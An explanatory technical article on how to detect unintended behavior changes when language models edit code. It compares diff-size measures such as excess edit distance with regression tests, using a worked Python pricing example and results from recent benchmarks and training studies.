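# Detecting unintended behavior changes outside the requested edit in generated code

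## What an unintended behavior change is, and why it is hard to rule out

An unintended behavior change is an observable change in a program's behavior that was neither requested nor necessary to carry out the requested edit. Programmers have long made such changes by accident, and language models that edit code make them too. For example, a developer asks for one change, and the model returns a file in which that change works but nearby code behaves differently. If the difference breaks something that used to work, it is a regression.

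These changes can get past experienced reviewers. The developers of scipy, a popular Python library for scientific computing, accepted a pull request (a proposed set of code changes, submitted for review with a title and description) to add "array API support" to the function `differential_entropy`. This support changes how the function handles different kinds of array internally. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, ran the old and new versions on the same fourteen numbers, and the result changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The description did not mention new results, and the developers had accepted the pull request without noticing the difference.

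Refactoring gives the cleanest measurement of unintended behavior changes by language models, because the right number of changes is zero. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes it as restructuring software "without changing its observable behavior". Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran each original and its rewrite on one or two thousand generated inputs. Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and finished in time, 933 gave a different output on at least one input, and 202 of those passed every test that came with the benchmark. The share of rewrites that changed behavior ranged from about 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Most of the six models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about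 current models, though the programs were also much simpler than real codebases.

### Preservation outside the intended-change region

Call the old program P and the new one P'. Let x be an input, and let obs(P, x) stand for everything a caller or user can detect when P runs on x. The request picks out a set of inputs D, the intended-change region, on which behavior is supposed to differ. P' preserves behavior if

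obs(P, x) = obs(P', x) for every input x outside D.

If the two sides differ for even one x outside D, the edit has not preserved behavior. The equation does not apply inside D, where the correct behavior of P' depends on what the developer asked for. A refactoring is not supposed to change behavior, so its D is empty.

A small function from an imaginary shop makes this concrete:

```python
def order_total(items, discount=0):
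    total = sum(i["cents"] * i["qty"] for i in items)
    return total * (100 - discount) // 100
```

Prices are in cents, the discount is a whole percentage, and `//` rounds the result down to a whole cent. If an item has no `"qty"` entry, the function raises a `KeyError`. The request is to count items without `"qty"` as one unit. D is therefore the set of calls in which at least one item lacks `"qty"`, and every other call should behave as before. Here are four patches a model might return. The line counts are additions plus deletions, so a replaced line counts twice.

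Patch A does what the developer asked and nothing else (2 changed lines):

```python
def order_total(items, discount=0):
    total = sum(i["cents"] * i.get("qty", 1) for i in items)
    return total * (100 - discount) // 100
```

Patch B makes the same change, but rewrites the sum as a loop, picks new variable names and splits the return line (8 changed lines). The results are identical to patch A's:

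```python
def order_total(items, discount=0):
    subtotal = 0
    for item in items:
        quantity = item.get("qty", 1)
        subtotal += item["cents"] * quantity
    percent_due = 100 - discount
    return subtotal * percent_due // 100
```

Patch C is patch A with `//` turned into `/` (4 changed lines):

```python
def order_total(items, discount=0):
    total = sum(i["cents"] * i.get("qty", 1) for i in items)
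    return total * (100 - discount) / 100
```

*PEP 238* introduced separate operators for true division (`/`) and floor division (`//`). A 999-cent item with 10% off used to cost 899 cents, but under patch C it costs 899.1 cents.

Patch D is patch A with the parameter `discount` renamed (3 lines replaced, so 6 changed). Patch D is unrelated to region D.

```python
def order_total(items, discount_pct=0):
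    total = sum(i["cents"] * i.get("qty", 1) for i in items)
    return total * (100 - discount_pct) // 100
```

The arithmetic is unchanged, and `order_total(cart, 10)` works as before. But Python also lets callers pass an argument by name, and `order_total(cart, discount=10)` now fails with a `TypeError`. Once somebody has used a parameter's name in a call, renaming the parameter is a breaking change. *PEP 570* (Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason for letting programmers declare parameters that callers can pass only by position. So x has to be the whole call, which includes how the caller passes the arguments as well as their values.

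Only A and B preserve behavior outside D, and this assumes that `items` is a list of ordinary dictionaries with whole-number prices and quantities. Row objects from Python's `sqlite3` module allow `row["qty"]` but have no `get` method, so both patches would crash on orders that the old code could total. Fractional prices can change the total only under patch B, because since version 3.12 Python's `sum` adds floating-point numbers more accurately than a plain loop does. Ten items at 0.1 cents each come to 1.0 under the old code and 0.0 under patch B. Such prices are unrealistic, but they show why a claim of "identical results" has to state which inputs it covers.

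Work on formal verification uses a similar definition. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) defines full equivalence as agreement between two versions on every input, old bugs included, so it would reject patch A as well as patches C and D. The paper's conditional equivalence requires agreement only on inputs where the old version satisfied φ, a property that marks the behavior worth preserving. In the shop example, φ could be "does not fail because a quantity is missing", and the inputs that violate it are exactly the inputs in D. The match is worse for new features, because D depends on the request, while φ is a judgment about the old program. If the shop wanted discounted totals rounded up instead of down, the old totals would not violate any natural φ, but D would include every order whose discounted total comes to a fraction of a cent.

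Developers seldom write D down. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a pull request to the video downloader yt-dlp that was meant to fix some Vimeo videos embedded in Patreon posts. The paper's tool inferred one behavior that should change (posts with an invalid embed should fall back to another file) and one that should not (posts with a working embed should download as before). So D is roughly the posts with invalid embeds. The patch added a check on each link but passed the link in a packed format that the checking function could not handle, so the check failed for every link and working embeds stopped working. The paper uses "regression" for any unintended behavior change, and this one is also a regression in the narrower sense.

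### What counts as observable

Return values, exceptions, printed output and stored data belong in obs, and so does running time if anyone depends on it. If a program reads files or calls other services, x must also include what those reads and calls return, so that both versions receive the same results.

We still have to choose how strictly obs compares results. With no discount, patch C returns 999.0 where the old code returned 999. Python's `==` treats the two as equal, but the difference will show in a receipt that prints the number and in any code that requires an integer. A strict comparison would therefore count patch C as misbehaving on every order, rather than only on a few discounted ones.

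Changes to undocumented behavior matter too, because users may depend on it. Engineers at Google have a rule of thumb called Hyrum's Law: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, regardless of what the documentation promises. Their example is the order in which a program gets items back out of a hash-based set. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, and some languages deliberately shuffle it to discourage them. Yet some code uses the shuffling as a crude random-number generator and would break if the order became fixed again.

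Taken literally, though, the law makes preservation impossible. Patch B runs at a slightly different speed from the old function, and its error traces show different line numbers. Obs therefore has to leave some differences out, and Charalambous and colleagues include only what the caller uses. In their example, a function that shrinks a box fails to reduce the height. The fix changes the height, but the caller reads only the width, so nothing has changed for that caller. This works well when all the callers can be inspected. The maintainers of a public library cannot see most of theirs, so they have to choose between a narrow obs that misses real breakage and a wide one that flags differences nobody cares about.

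### More text and more behavior

The number of lines a patch changes doesn't show whether it changes behavior unintentionally. Patch B changes four times as many lines as patch A but no additional behavior, while patch C's fault is one deleted character. Writing `i.get("qty") or 1` instead of `i.get("qty", 1)` would change 2 lines, the same as patch A, but Python treats 0 as false, so an item with quantity 0 would now be charged as one unit.

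Large edits are still a reasonable concern. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a function with an off-by-one bug that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion and resampling. Both the one-line fix and the long rewrite pass the task's five tests, so the extra code was not needed to pass them, but this does not show that the extra code preserves behavior. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 530 heavily rewritten repairs that passed their tests, 34.7% showed what they call contract drift, meaning changed outputs, side effects or mutation of data. That figure is uncertain, since five models labeling a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this category. Even so, it suggests that many large rewrites change behavior and many do not, and that line counts alone cannot show which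 ones do.

### Tests, oracles and rewards

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Two tests for the shop might look like this:

```python
def test_discount():
    assert order_total([{"cents": 1000, "qty": 1}], 10) == 900

def test_missing_qty():
    assert order_total([{"cents": 250}]) == 250
```

`test_discount` is a pass-to-pass test because it passes on the old code and should still pass after the edit. `test_missing_qty` is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and should pass after the edit. A project's regression suite is the set of stored tests that developers rerun after each change.

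The oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right, which here is the number after `==`. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of a test's inputs from the source of its expected outputs, because the two can differ. Dristi and Dwyer, for instance, used an automatic generator for the inputs and the old version of the code as the oracle. The old version is a sound oracle outside D but not inside it, where using it would make a crash the expected result for an order without a quantity.

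All four patches pass both tests. Under patch C the discounted total is 900.0, which Python counts as equal to 900, and patch D survives because `test_discount` passes the discount by position. One more test catches both:

```python
def test_odd_cents():
    assert order_total([{"cents": 999, "qty": 1}], discount=10) == 899
```

Liang and colleagues recommend treating a pass as evidence about the tested behavior and no more, and the first two tests show why.

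The same gap matters when tests help to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the training system gives each one a numerical reward based on its outcome. The system then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this by comparing rollouts on the same task. To score each rollout, it subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward and usually divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Zhu and colleagues used a method of this kind with 16 attempted repairs per broken program, and their reward combined test results with the size of the edit.

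Suppose patches A to D are four rollouts, and the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. With only the first two tests, all four patches get a reward of 1. The average is also 1, so every score is 0 and training doesn't make the model more likely to produce A or less likely to produce C. With `test_odd_cents` included, A and B get 1 while C and D get 0. The average falls to 0.5, so before any division A and B score +0.5 and C and D score −0.5. If the reward also subtracted a small amount for each changed line, B would score below A even though B's behavior is correct. With a penalty of more than a sixth of a point per line, B's score would fall below zero and training would make the model less likely to produce it.

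### Why no check settles every case

For programs in general, no number of tests is enough for a checker to be sure that behavior is unchanged. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of program behavior for all programs. Whether a program behaves the same as another given program is such a property.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Suppose we add a first line to patch A that runs an unrelated, silent program on a fixed input and discards the result. The new function returns exactly what patch A returns (ignoring running time) if that program finishes, and never returns if it doesn't. A checker that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm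 can do.

The theorem implies that no single procedure works for every pair of programs, but proofs about particular pairs are still possible. Anyone comfortable with Python can quickly convince themselves that A and B agree on whole numbers. Two versions of a program usually share most of their code, and *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) reports a belief in the field that comparing them is easier in practice than verifying the new version against assertions. Comparing them also doesn't require anyone to write those assertions.

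Restricting the problem to a finite one makes it decidable in principle, but often no more practical to solve. For example, orders of exactly three items, with prices up to 10,000 cents, quantities up to 100 and whole-number discounts from 0 to 100, allow about 10^20 possible calls. Running them all at a billion calls per second would take about 3,200 years.

Every practical method therefore samples the inputs, restricts the domain or measures a stand-in for behavior. The size of the textual diff is one stand-in, because an edit that touches fewer lines has fewer places to go wrong. A project's regression tests sample the inputs its developers chose to keep, along with the expected results. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, often thousands of generated ones, and compares the results. A proof of equivalence covers every input in a stated domain, typically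 under assumptions about things like termination. A module's API surface is the names, parameters, defaults, types and exceptions through which other code uses it. Comparing the old and new surfaces can catch a renamed parameter, like the one in patch D, without running the program.

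## The case for diff size, and how well it tracks behavior

An empty edit cannot change behavior, because P' is then identical to P. Similarly, a self-contained function will usually do what it did before if its text stays the same. A function that calls a helper or reads a global setting can behave differently when the helper or setting changes. With that exception, a model can't have introduced a mistake into a line it didn't touch. A smaller diff also gives a reviewer fewer lines to read.

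Diff size is also much easier to get than evidence about behavior. A short script can compute it from two text files in a fraction of a second, and it always gives the same answer for the same pair. It doesn't need tests, a working build or realistic inputs, so it works on code that is awkward to run, such as a function that charges a customer's card. It is also fast enough to apply to every rollout in a long training run.

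The raw size of an edit doesn't show how much of it was necessary, since a new feature may need 200 lines. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt to measure the unnecessary part. It introduced 105 Python editing tasks and a measure called ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that a task's tests never run. The team required its test suites to reach every line of code, so a changed line that no test runs is probably surplus. But ExcessCode needs a good test suite, so it loses one of the main advantages of diff size, and it doesn't count surplus lines that the tests happen to run.

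### Excess edit distance

Zhu and colleagues built tasks whose smallest repair is known in advance. They started with 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, and damaged each solution in one or two places, typically by changing `<` to `<=`, shifting a list index by one or swapping `max` for `min`. The known repair is to undo the damage. They kept a damaged program only if it failed the original tests. The functions average about ten executable lines. Half of the known repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or bracket), and none changes more than two lines.

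Let C be the damaged function, G the known repair and M the model's repair. The distance d(X, Y) is the smallest number of tokens that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer of the two. The excess edit distance is

d(M, C) − d(G, C).

A value of zero means the model changed as much code as the known repair does, and a large positive value means it changed much more. Zhu and colleagues ignore comments and formatting. They average only over repairs that pass the tests, because otherwise a model could get an excellent score by returning the broken function unchanged.

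In the shop function example, C is the old `order_total` and G is patch A. Patch A needs 6 token edits and its body has 32 tokens, so d(G, C) is about 0.19. Patch C needs one more edit, which gives it an excess of 1/32, or about 0.03. Patch B needs 29 edits and has 37 tokens, so its excess is about 0.60. Patch D also has an excess of about 0.03, because the measure compares only function bodies and misses the new parameter name in the first line. This omission matters little in the benchmark, where the prompt included an instruction not to change function signatures.

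Models that repair code well can still rewrite a lot of it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8% of the tasks with a mean excess of 0.070, while GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort passed 82.3% with a mean excess of 0.299. Part of the difference comes from how the models interpret the request. The basic prompt ended with a request to fix and complete the function, and a second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, this clause lowered the mean excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of tasks passed by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's mean excess fell by nearly half.

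The measure agrees well with human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Excluding ties, most of them found the patch with lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. However, the sample is small, and the developers were judging how well each patch preserved the original implementation, which is mostly about the text. A developer could reasonably call patch C very faithful and still overlook the missing slash.

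In a separate audit, one annotator read 100 passing repairs with high excess to check whether they contained unnecessary code. The annotator found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and found four unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits. High excess is therefore a good warning sign, but roughly one in six of the repairs it flags is a valid alternative fix.

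### What the extra code does

Unnecessary code may still be harmless. GPT-5.5 labeled the 530 heavily rewritten repairs, which were those that passed the tests with an excess of 0.5 or more. Each could get several labels. It marked 64.2% as adding broad checks or fallbacks, 63.2% as solving the whole task again instead of patching the code, and 34.7% as having contract drift, the label most relevant to unintended behavior changes. In one example, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that logs CPU usage. Its version passed the tests but collected the measurements and wrote them as a single JSON array, while the original wrote one record per line. Any program that reads the log line by line would probably break.

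A model assigned these labels by reading the diffs, and nobody ran the two versions to confirm that their behavior differed. Models also agreed less on contract drift than on any other label.

A rate among large rewrites also can't show how often small edits change behavior. An appendix to the paper partly fills this gap with GPT-5.5's labels for all 8,195 passing repairs. The last row differs slightly from the 34.7% above because GPT-5.5 labeled the large rewrites a second time.

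| Excess edit distance | Passing repairs | Labeled contract drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 2,644 | 1.6% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 1,432 | 17.9% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 2,083 | 29.3% |
| Above 0.3, below 0.5 | 1,506 | 32.9% |
| 0.5 or more | 530 | 36.4% |

Most of the rise happens at the bottom of the scale. Beyond an excess of 0.1, much larger rewrites are only slightly more likely to be labeled as contract drift. The largest rewrites are also fairly rare, so a reviewer who inspected only those would see only about 12% of the repairs with that label.

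The 1.6% in the first row probably makes small edits look safer than they are in general. The known repair in these tasks is tiny, so a passing repair of the same size usually just undoes the damage and restores the original function exactly. Ordinary requests have no earlier correct version to restore.

### Training a model to make small edits

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether training can teach a model to make small edits. They compared four methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, using 4,141 damaged programs. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the known repairs. In rejection-sampled fine-tuning, the model wrote eight repairs per program and then trained on the three smallest edits that passed. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the same eight attempts but trained the model to prefer the smallest passing edit over the largest. The fourth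 method was GRPO, a type of reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning reward was 0.1 − e for a passing repair, where e is the excess edit distance, and −0.2 for a failing one. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a failing one.

The shop patches show how this can favor faulty patches over a correct one when tests are weak. With only `test_discount` and `test_missing_qty`, patch A scores 0.10, patches C and D about 0.07, and patch B about −0.50. The group's average is about −0.06, so training would make the model more likely to produce the faulty patches C and D and less likely to produce the correct patch B. Adding `test_odd_cents` lowers C and D to −0.2, but B still scores lowest.

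The reward worked well on the tasks it was designed for. The table gives results for the kinds of damage used in training and for 20 kinds the model had not seen. The untrained model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark.

| Method | Passed, familiar damage | Passed, new damage | Excess, new damage | LiveCodeBench change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
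| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to reverse the particular kinds of damage it had seen. The fine-tuned model's tiny excess on new damage is misleading because it covers only the minority of repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning repaired about as many programs as DPO with roughly half the excess, and it was the only method that didn't lower the model's general coding score. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exactly one fault per program, reinforcement learning cut the untrained model's excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and left the pass rate about the same. DPO made even smaller edits but repaired noticeably fewer programs.

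In the next experiment, rewarding correctness alone gave a pass rate of 73.5% and an excess of 0.189, compared with 78.2% and 0.050 for the full reward. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) reports a related pattern in Python and Verilog (a hardware description language), where ordinary GRPO training improved repair accuracy but made the edits substantially larger. Tests that only check whether a repair works do not penalize longer edits.

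Rewarding small edits alone did surprisingly well, with a pass rate of 77.5% and an excess of 0.070. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to how they built the data, in which a correct solution is also a minimal edit, so the result doesn't show that a size reward could replace tests. For an ordinary request, nobody knows the minimal edit, and a reward for smallness alone would be highest when the model changes nothing. Other designs also keep a reward for working code. *CROCODIL* (2026), for example, multiplies a similarity term by an execution term.

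Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, using only bugs that lie within a single method. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. So the models also made smaller edits in another language and on bugs that people wrote by accident. But they fixed so few bugs that the pass rates are weak evidence about correctness. The training experiments also didn't measure contract drift, so they show that a model can learn to make smaller edits, but not whether it then makes fewer unintended behavior changes.

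### Small edits that change behavior

Diff size ranks patches B and C in the wrong order, since the harmless patch B has an excess about 19 times that of patch C. Edit distance weights every token equally, so replacing `//` with `/` adds the same amount to the distance as renaming one occurrence of a variable.

*Comparing Fine-Grained Source Code Changes And Code Churn For Bug Prediction* (Giger, Pinzger and Gall, 2011) points out the same weakness in line counts. Renaming a local variable and renaming a method may each show up as one changed line, but other files can depend on the method's name. The paper also describes a file in Eclipse, a programming environment, in which developers changed 81 lines over eight revisions but altered only the indentation and the license notice.

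Giger and colleagues parsed successive versions of each file and counted changes to the program's structure, such as an added statement or a changed condition. Across 15 Eclipse plugins, the average rank correlation with the number of bugs in a file was 0.74 for these structural changes and 0.62 for changed lines. Line counts were informative, but the structural measure, which ignores formatting, did better in 12 of the 15 projects.

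A recent experiment suggests that the kind of edit can matter more than its size. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an AI agent refactor 24,620 single-file solutions to programming contest problems. The agent refactored every file twice. The first condition gave it a general instruction to improve maintainability, and the second also gave it a tool that reports design problems in the code. The tool comes from CodeScene, a company where one of the three authors works. The agent couldn't see the tests in either condition. With the tool's guidance it changed fewer lines but failed the tests more often, in all three languages:

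| Language | Median changed lines, unguided | Median changed lines, guided | Failed tests, unguided | Failed tests, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 226 | 179 | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| Java | 139 | 103 | 12.6% | 19.1% |
| Python | 112 | 88 | 12.1% | 15.5% |

The likely reason is that the agent was making different edits. In Java, variable renames fell from 41% of its refactoring steps without guidance to 16% with it, while Extract Method, which moves a block of code into a new function, rose from 6% to 45%. The shift in Python was in the same direction, and the researchers' detection software didn't cover C++. To extract a method, the agent has to work out which variables the block reads and changes, and pass them in and out correctly. Consistently renaming a local variable can touch dozens of lines without changing what the program computes.

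The experiment compared two ways of instructing an agent. It didn't test renames and extractions separately, and the guided agent also had a different prompt and took about twice as many turns. Part of the rise in C++ test failures may come from how Hagatulah and colleagues counted failures. They recorded each one only at the first stage where it occurred, and fewer guided C++ programs failed to compile or crashed, so more got far enough to fail a test. That doesn't explain Java, where test failures rose by half even though compile errors stayed level and crashes became more common.

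Renames also look safer in this experiment than they would in a library. A contest program reads input and prints an answer, and no code outside the file calls its functions. Renaming a parameter, as in patch D, would not break a contest program as long as the agent updated the calls within the file.

### Code churn and defects

For decades, researchers have studied the link between the number of bugs and the amount of code that developers add, change or delete over some period, which they usually call code churn. The best-known result comes from *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005), which compared Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack. The code had about 45 million lines and compiled into 2,465 binaries (program files).

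Nagappan and Ball tried to predict each binary's defects per thousand lines. Absolute measures, such as the number of changed lines, explained only about 5% of the variation. Relative measures, such as changed lines as a share of all lines and changed files as a share of all files, together explained 81%. Some of that advantage may be an artifact, since defects per thousand lines and changed lines per total lines are both divided by the binary's size. Still, the result is a reason to measure an edit relative to the code around it, as excess edit distance does.

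This is evidence about where bugs are concentrated in a large product over many months of work. It doesn't show that a particular large edit is likely to be faulty or that a small one is safe. A binary may change a lot because it was already full of bugs or because its task is difficult, and either could lead to more defects regardless of the size of individual edits.

Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, tested an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong. Using the change history of part of a telephone-switching system, with nearly two million lines of code, they found that fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error. This is good evidence that small edits are usually safe. The figure may be too low, because they counted a change as faulty only if a later bug fix altered the same lines, and developers sometimes fix a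 bug somewhere else. A low error rate also doesn't guarantee low losses, since they mention a one-character change that reportedly cost a company 1.6 billion dollars.

Another problem with applying this figure to code models is that developers tend to make one-line changes when the task is simple, so the low error rate partly reflects easy tasks. Someone choosing between two patches for the same request needs to know whether the shorter one is safer, which a comparison across different tasks can't show. The table of contract drift labels comes closer to showing this, because Zhu and colleagues measured each edit against the known repair for the same function.

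Evidence on AI-written changes in real projects is recent and inconclusive. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared about 24,000 merged pull requests from AI agents with about 5,000 from people. The agents' pull requests tended to be smaller and touch fewer files, but the paper leaves any link to defects for future work. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of human ones. Together, these results fit the idea that smaller edits are safer, although agents may also have received easier tasks.

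*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) provides evidence against diff size as a signal. In its data, 34% of AI-written commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human commits. Yet AI-written commits came immediately before a human bug fix to the same file less often than their share of all commits would predict. For Claude Code, the rate was a third of what would be expected. This is only a rough indicator, because the last commit before a fix isn't necessarily the one that caused the bug. But edit size alone can't easily explain both sets of findings.

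Size looks even less useful for identifying individual bad changes. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark of real pull requests, those that caused regressions were typically about as large as those that didn't, though a few were far larger. A size limit strict enough to block the typical regression would therefore also block many harmless changes.

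## The case for the project's own regression tests

Unlike diff size, a regression suite gives direct evidence about behavior. Its tests fail if an edit changes a tested result and pass otherwise, whether the edit is a single character or a long rewrite.

Developers also usually write tests for behavior they care about, and they often add one after fixing a bug so that the bug doesn't come back. A suite that has grown for ten years contains many decisions about what to protect, some of which a newcomer would struggle to guess from the code.

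Tests are also convenient because most large projects already run them through continuous integration (CI), which builds the program and runs the test suite whenever somebody proposes a change. Each test passes or fails, and the name of a failing test helps a developer or a model find the broken behavior. These suites do stop faulty changes in practice. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests by AI agents in which CI failures and regressions were among the most common reasons for rejection.

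### Pass-to-pass tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects. The agent gets an issue description and a copy of the project from before the developers fixed the issue, and has to write a patch. The developers' fix is the reference patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

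To sort the tests, the benchmark compares their results on the old code with their results after the reference patch:

| Old code | With the reference patch | Role in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass test |
| Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass test |
| Passes | Fails | None |
| Fails | Fails | None |

A task counts as resolved only if the agent's patch passes both sets, as Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, explain.

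The third row is there because some old tests ought to fail. Suppose the shop's suite contained this test, which passes if the call raises a `KeyError`:

```python
def test_missing_qty_is_an_error():
    with pytest.raises(KeyError):
        order_total([{"cents": 250}])
```

This test passes on the old code and fails under patch A because the developer asked for the behavior it checks to change. With patch A as the reference, the benchmark would leave this test out. The reference patch is therefore a rough guide to D, the intended-change region. If a test passes both before and after the reference patch, the benchmark treats the tested behavior as unaffected by the request.

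All four shop patches fail this test. Everyday development has no reference patch, so somebody has to work out that the test is out of date and that the patches handle missing quantities correctly.

### Regression test selection

Running a whole test suite can take hours, and coding agents propose changes much faster than people do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's CI job volume grew 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched its test selection service three times before finding a sustainable solution.

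Regression test selection means running only the tests that an edit could affect. A tool first records which files, classes or functions each test depends on, either by tracking what the test loads as it runs or by following imports and calls in the source code. When a developer changes a file, the tool runs the tests that depend on it. An edit to `order_total` would trigger the tests for invoices and checkout, but not the ones for password resets.

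Skipping tests loses nothing if the record of dependencies is complete, because the skipped tests would have given the same results as before. But the record is often incomplete. For instance, Python code can pick a function at run time from a string, and an analysis of the source may miss that link. Recording dependencies on whole files instead of single functions reduces this risk but requires running more tests.

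Leaving tests out can let faulty patches pass. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called PatchDiff, in which running all the available developer tests exposed 68 faulty patches among 877 that had passed SWE-bench Verified's own checks.

### Giving an agent a map from code to tests

Alonso and colleagues apply test selection before the agent submits its patch, so that the agent can repair any damage itself. Their tool, TDAD, parses a Python project and links tests to code through file names (`test_foo.py` probably tests `foo.py`), calls and imports. It ranks a test that directly exercises the changed code above one that only imports the changed file. TDAD produces a text file that lists the related tests for each source file. After making its fix, the agent searches this file, runs the tests it finds and corrects any failures.

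The main experiment ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model small enough for consumer hardware, on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent had three versions. The first had a default prompt, the second also had instructions to work test-first, which means writing a test before the code that should pass it, and the third had the test-first instructions and the map.

| | Default prompt | Test-first | Test-first with map |
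|---|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Pass-to-pass tests failed | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches failing at least one | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches failing all of them | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Tasks resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |

The share of failed tests fell by 70% with the map, but the number of patches that caused a regression barely changed, from 26 with the default prompt to 25 with the map. The percentage of patches that caused a regression rose slightly, but only because the agent submitted fewer patches.

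The two measures disagree because a patch that breaks 322 tests counts 322 times in the first and once in the second. Alonso and colleagues list some of the worst cases. Two patches from the default agent broke every pass-to-pass test for their tasks, accounting for 402 of its 562 failures. Four patches from the test-first agent account for 683 of its 799. Nearly all of the difference between the three versions comes from these six patches. Without them, the failure rates would be 1.8% for the default prompt and 1.6% for test-first, against 1.8% with the map.

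A patch that fails every test has probably stopped the code from loading, for example through a syntax error or a bad import. This is serious, but almost any test would reveal it. The map may have helped mainly by getting the agent to run at least one test before submitting.

Some of the difference also depends on which tasks each agent attempted. Two of the test-first agent's four listed disasters were on tasks where the default agent submitted nothing, and the agent with the map submitted nothing for any of the four. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that test-first instructions cause damage. A second experiment, with 25 tasks and a different small model, produced no regressions with or without the map, so it couldn't resolve the question. Alonso and colleagues caution that larger models may respond differently to test-first instructions.

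### Regressions over many rounds

A SWE-bench task covers a single change, while real projects go through thousands, any of which can break something. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks that each start from an old version of a project. The goal is to pass the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second agent edits the code to meet them, and the benchmark then runs the tests again. A task lasts up to 20 rounds.

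Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Small risks add up over a long task. A model with an independent 7% chance of causing a regression in each round would complete 20 rounds without one only 23% of the time.

The prompt forbade the second agent to run any tests, so these results show how often models break things when they can't check their own work. An agent that sees a failure immediately might repair it before it affects anyone else. Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent but smaller in later rounds, though each trend held for only slightly more than half of the models.

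Newer models still break behavior that used to work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 tasks in which a user adds requirements in stages. To succeed, the final program must meet every requirement and pass a separate baseline suite that tests what the project did before the task began. When the researchers later rechecked requirements that had already been met, 11.4% failed. That figure covers features the agent had built earlier in the same task, not damage to the project's original behavior.

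*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of 20 requests. For every model, the most common first failure was completing the request but breaking something else, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. Tests that had passed before the request caught 1,251 of the 1,329 regressions (94%), and newly written hidden tests caught the other 78. The 94% overstates how much a suite catches, because the total excludes regressions that no test detected.

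### Faults the tests miss

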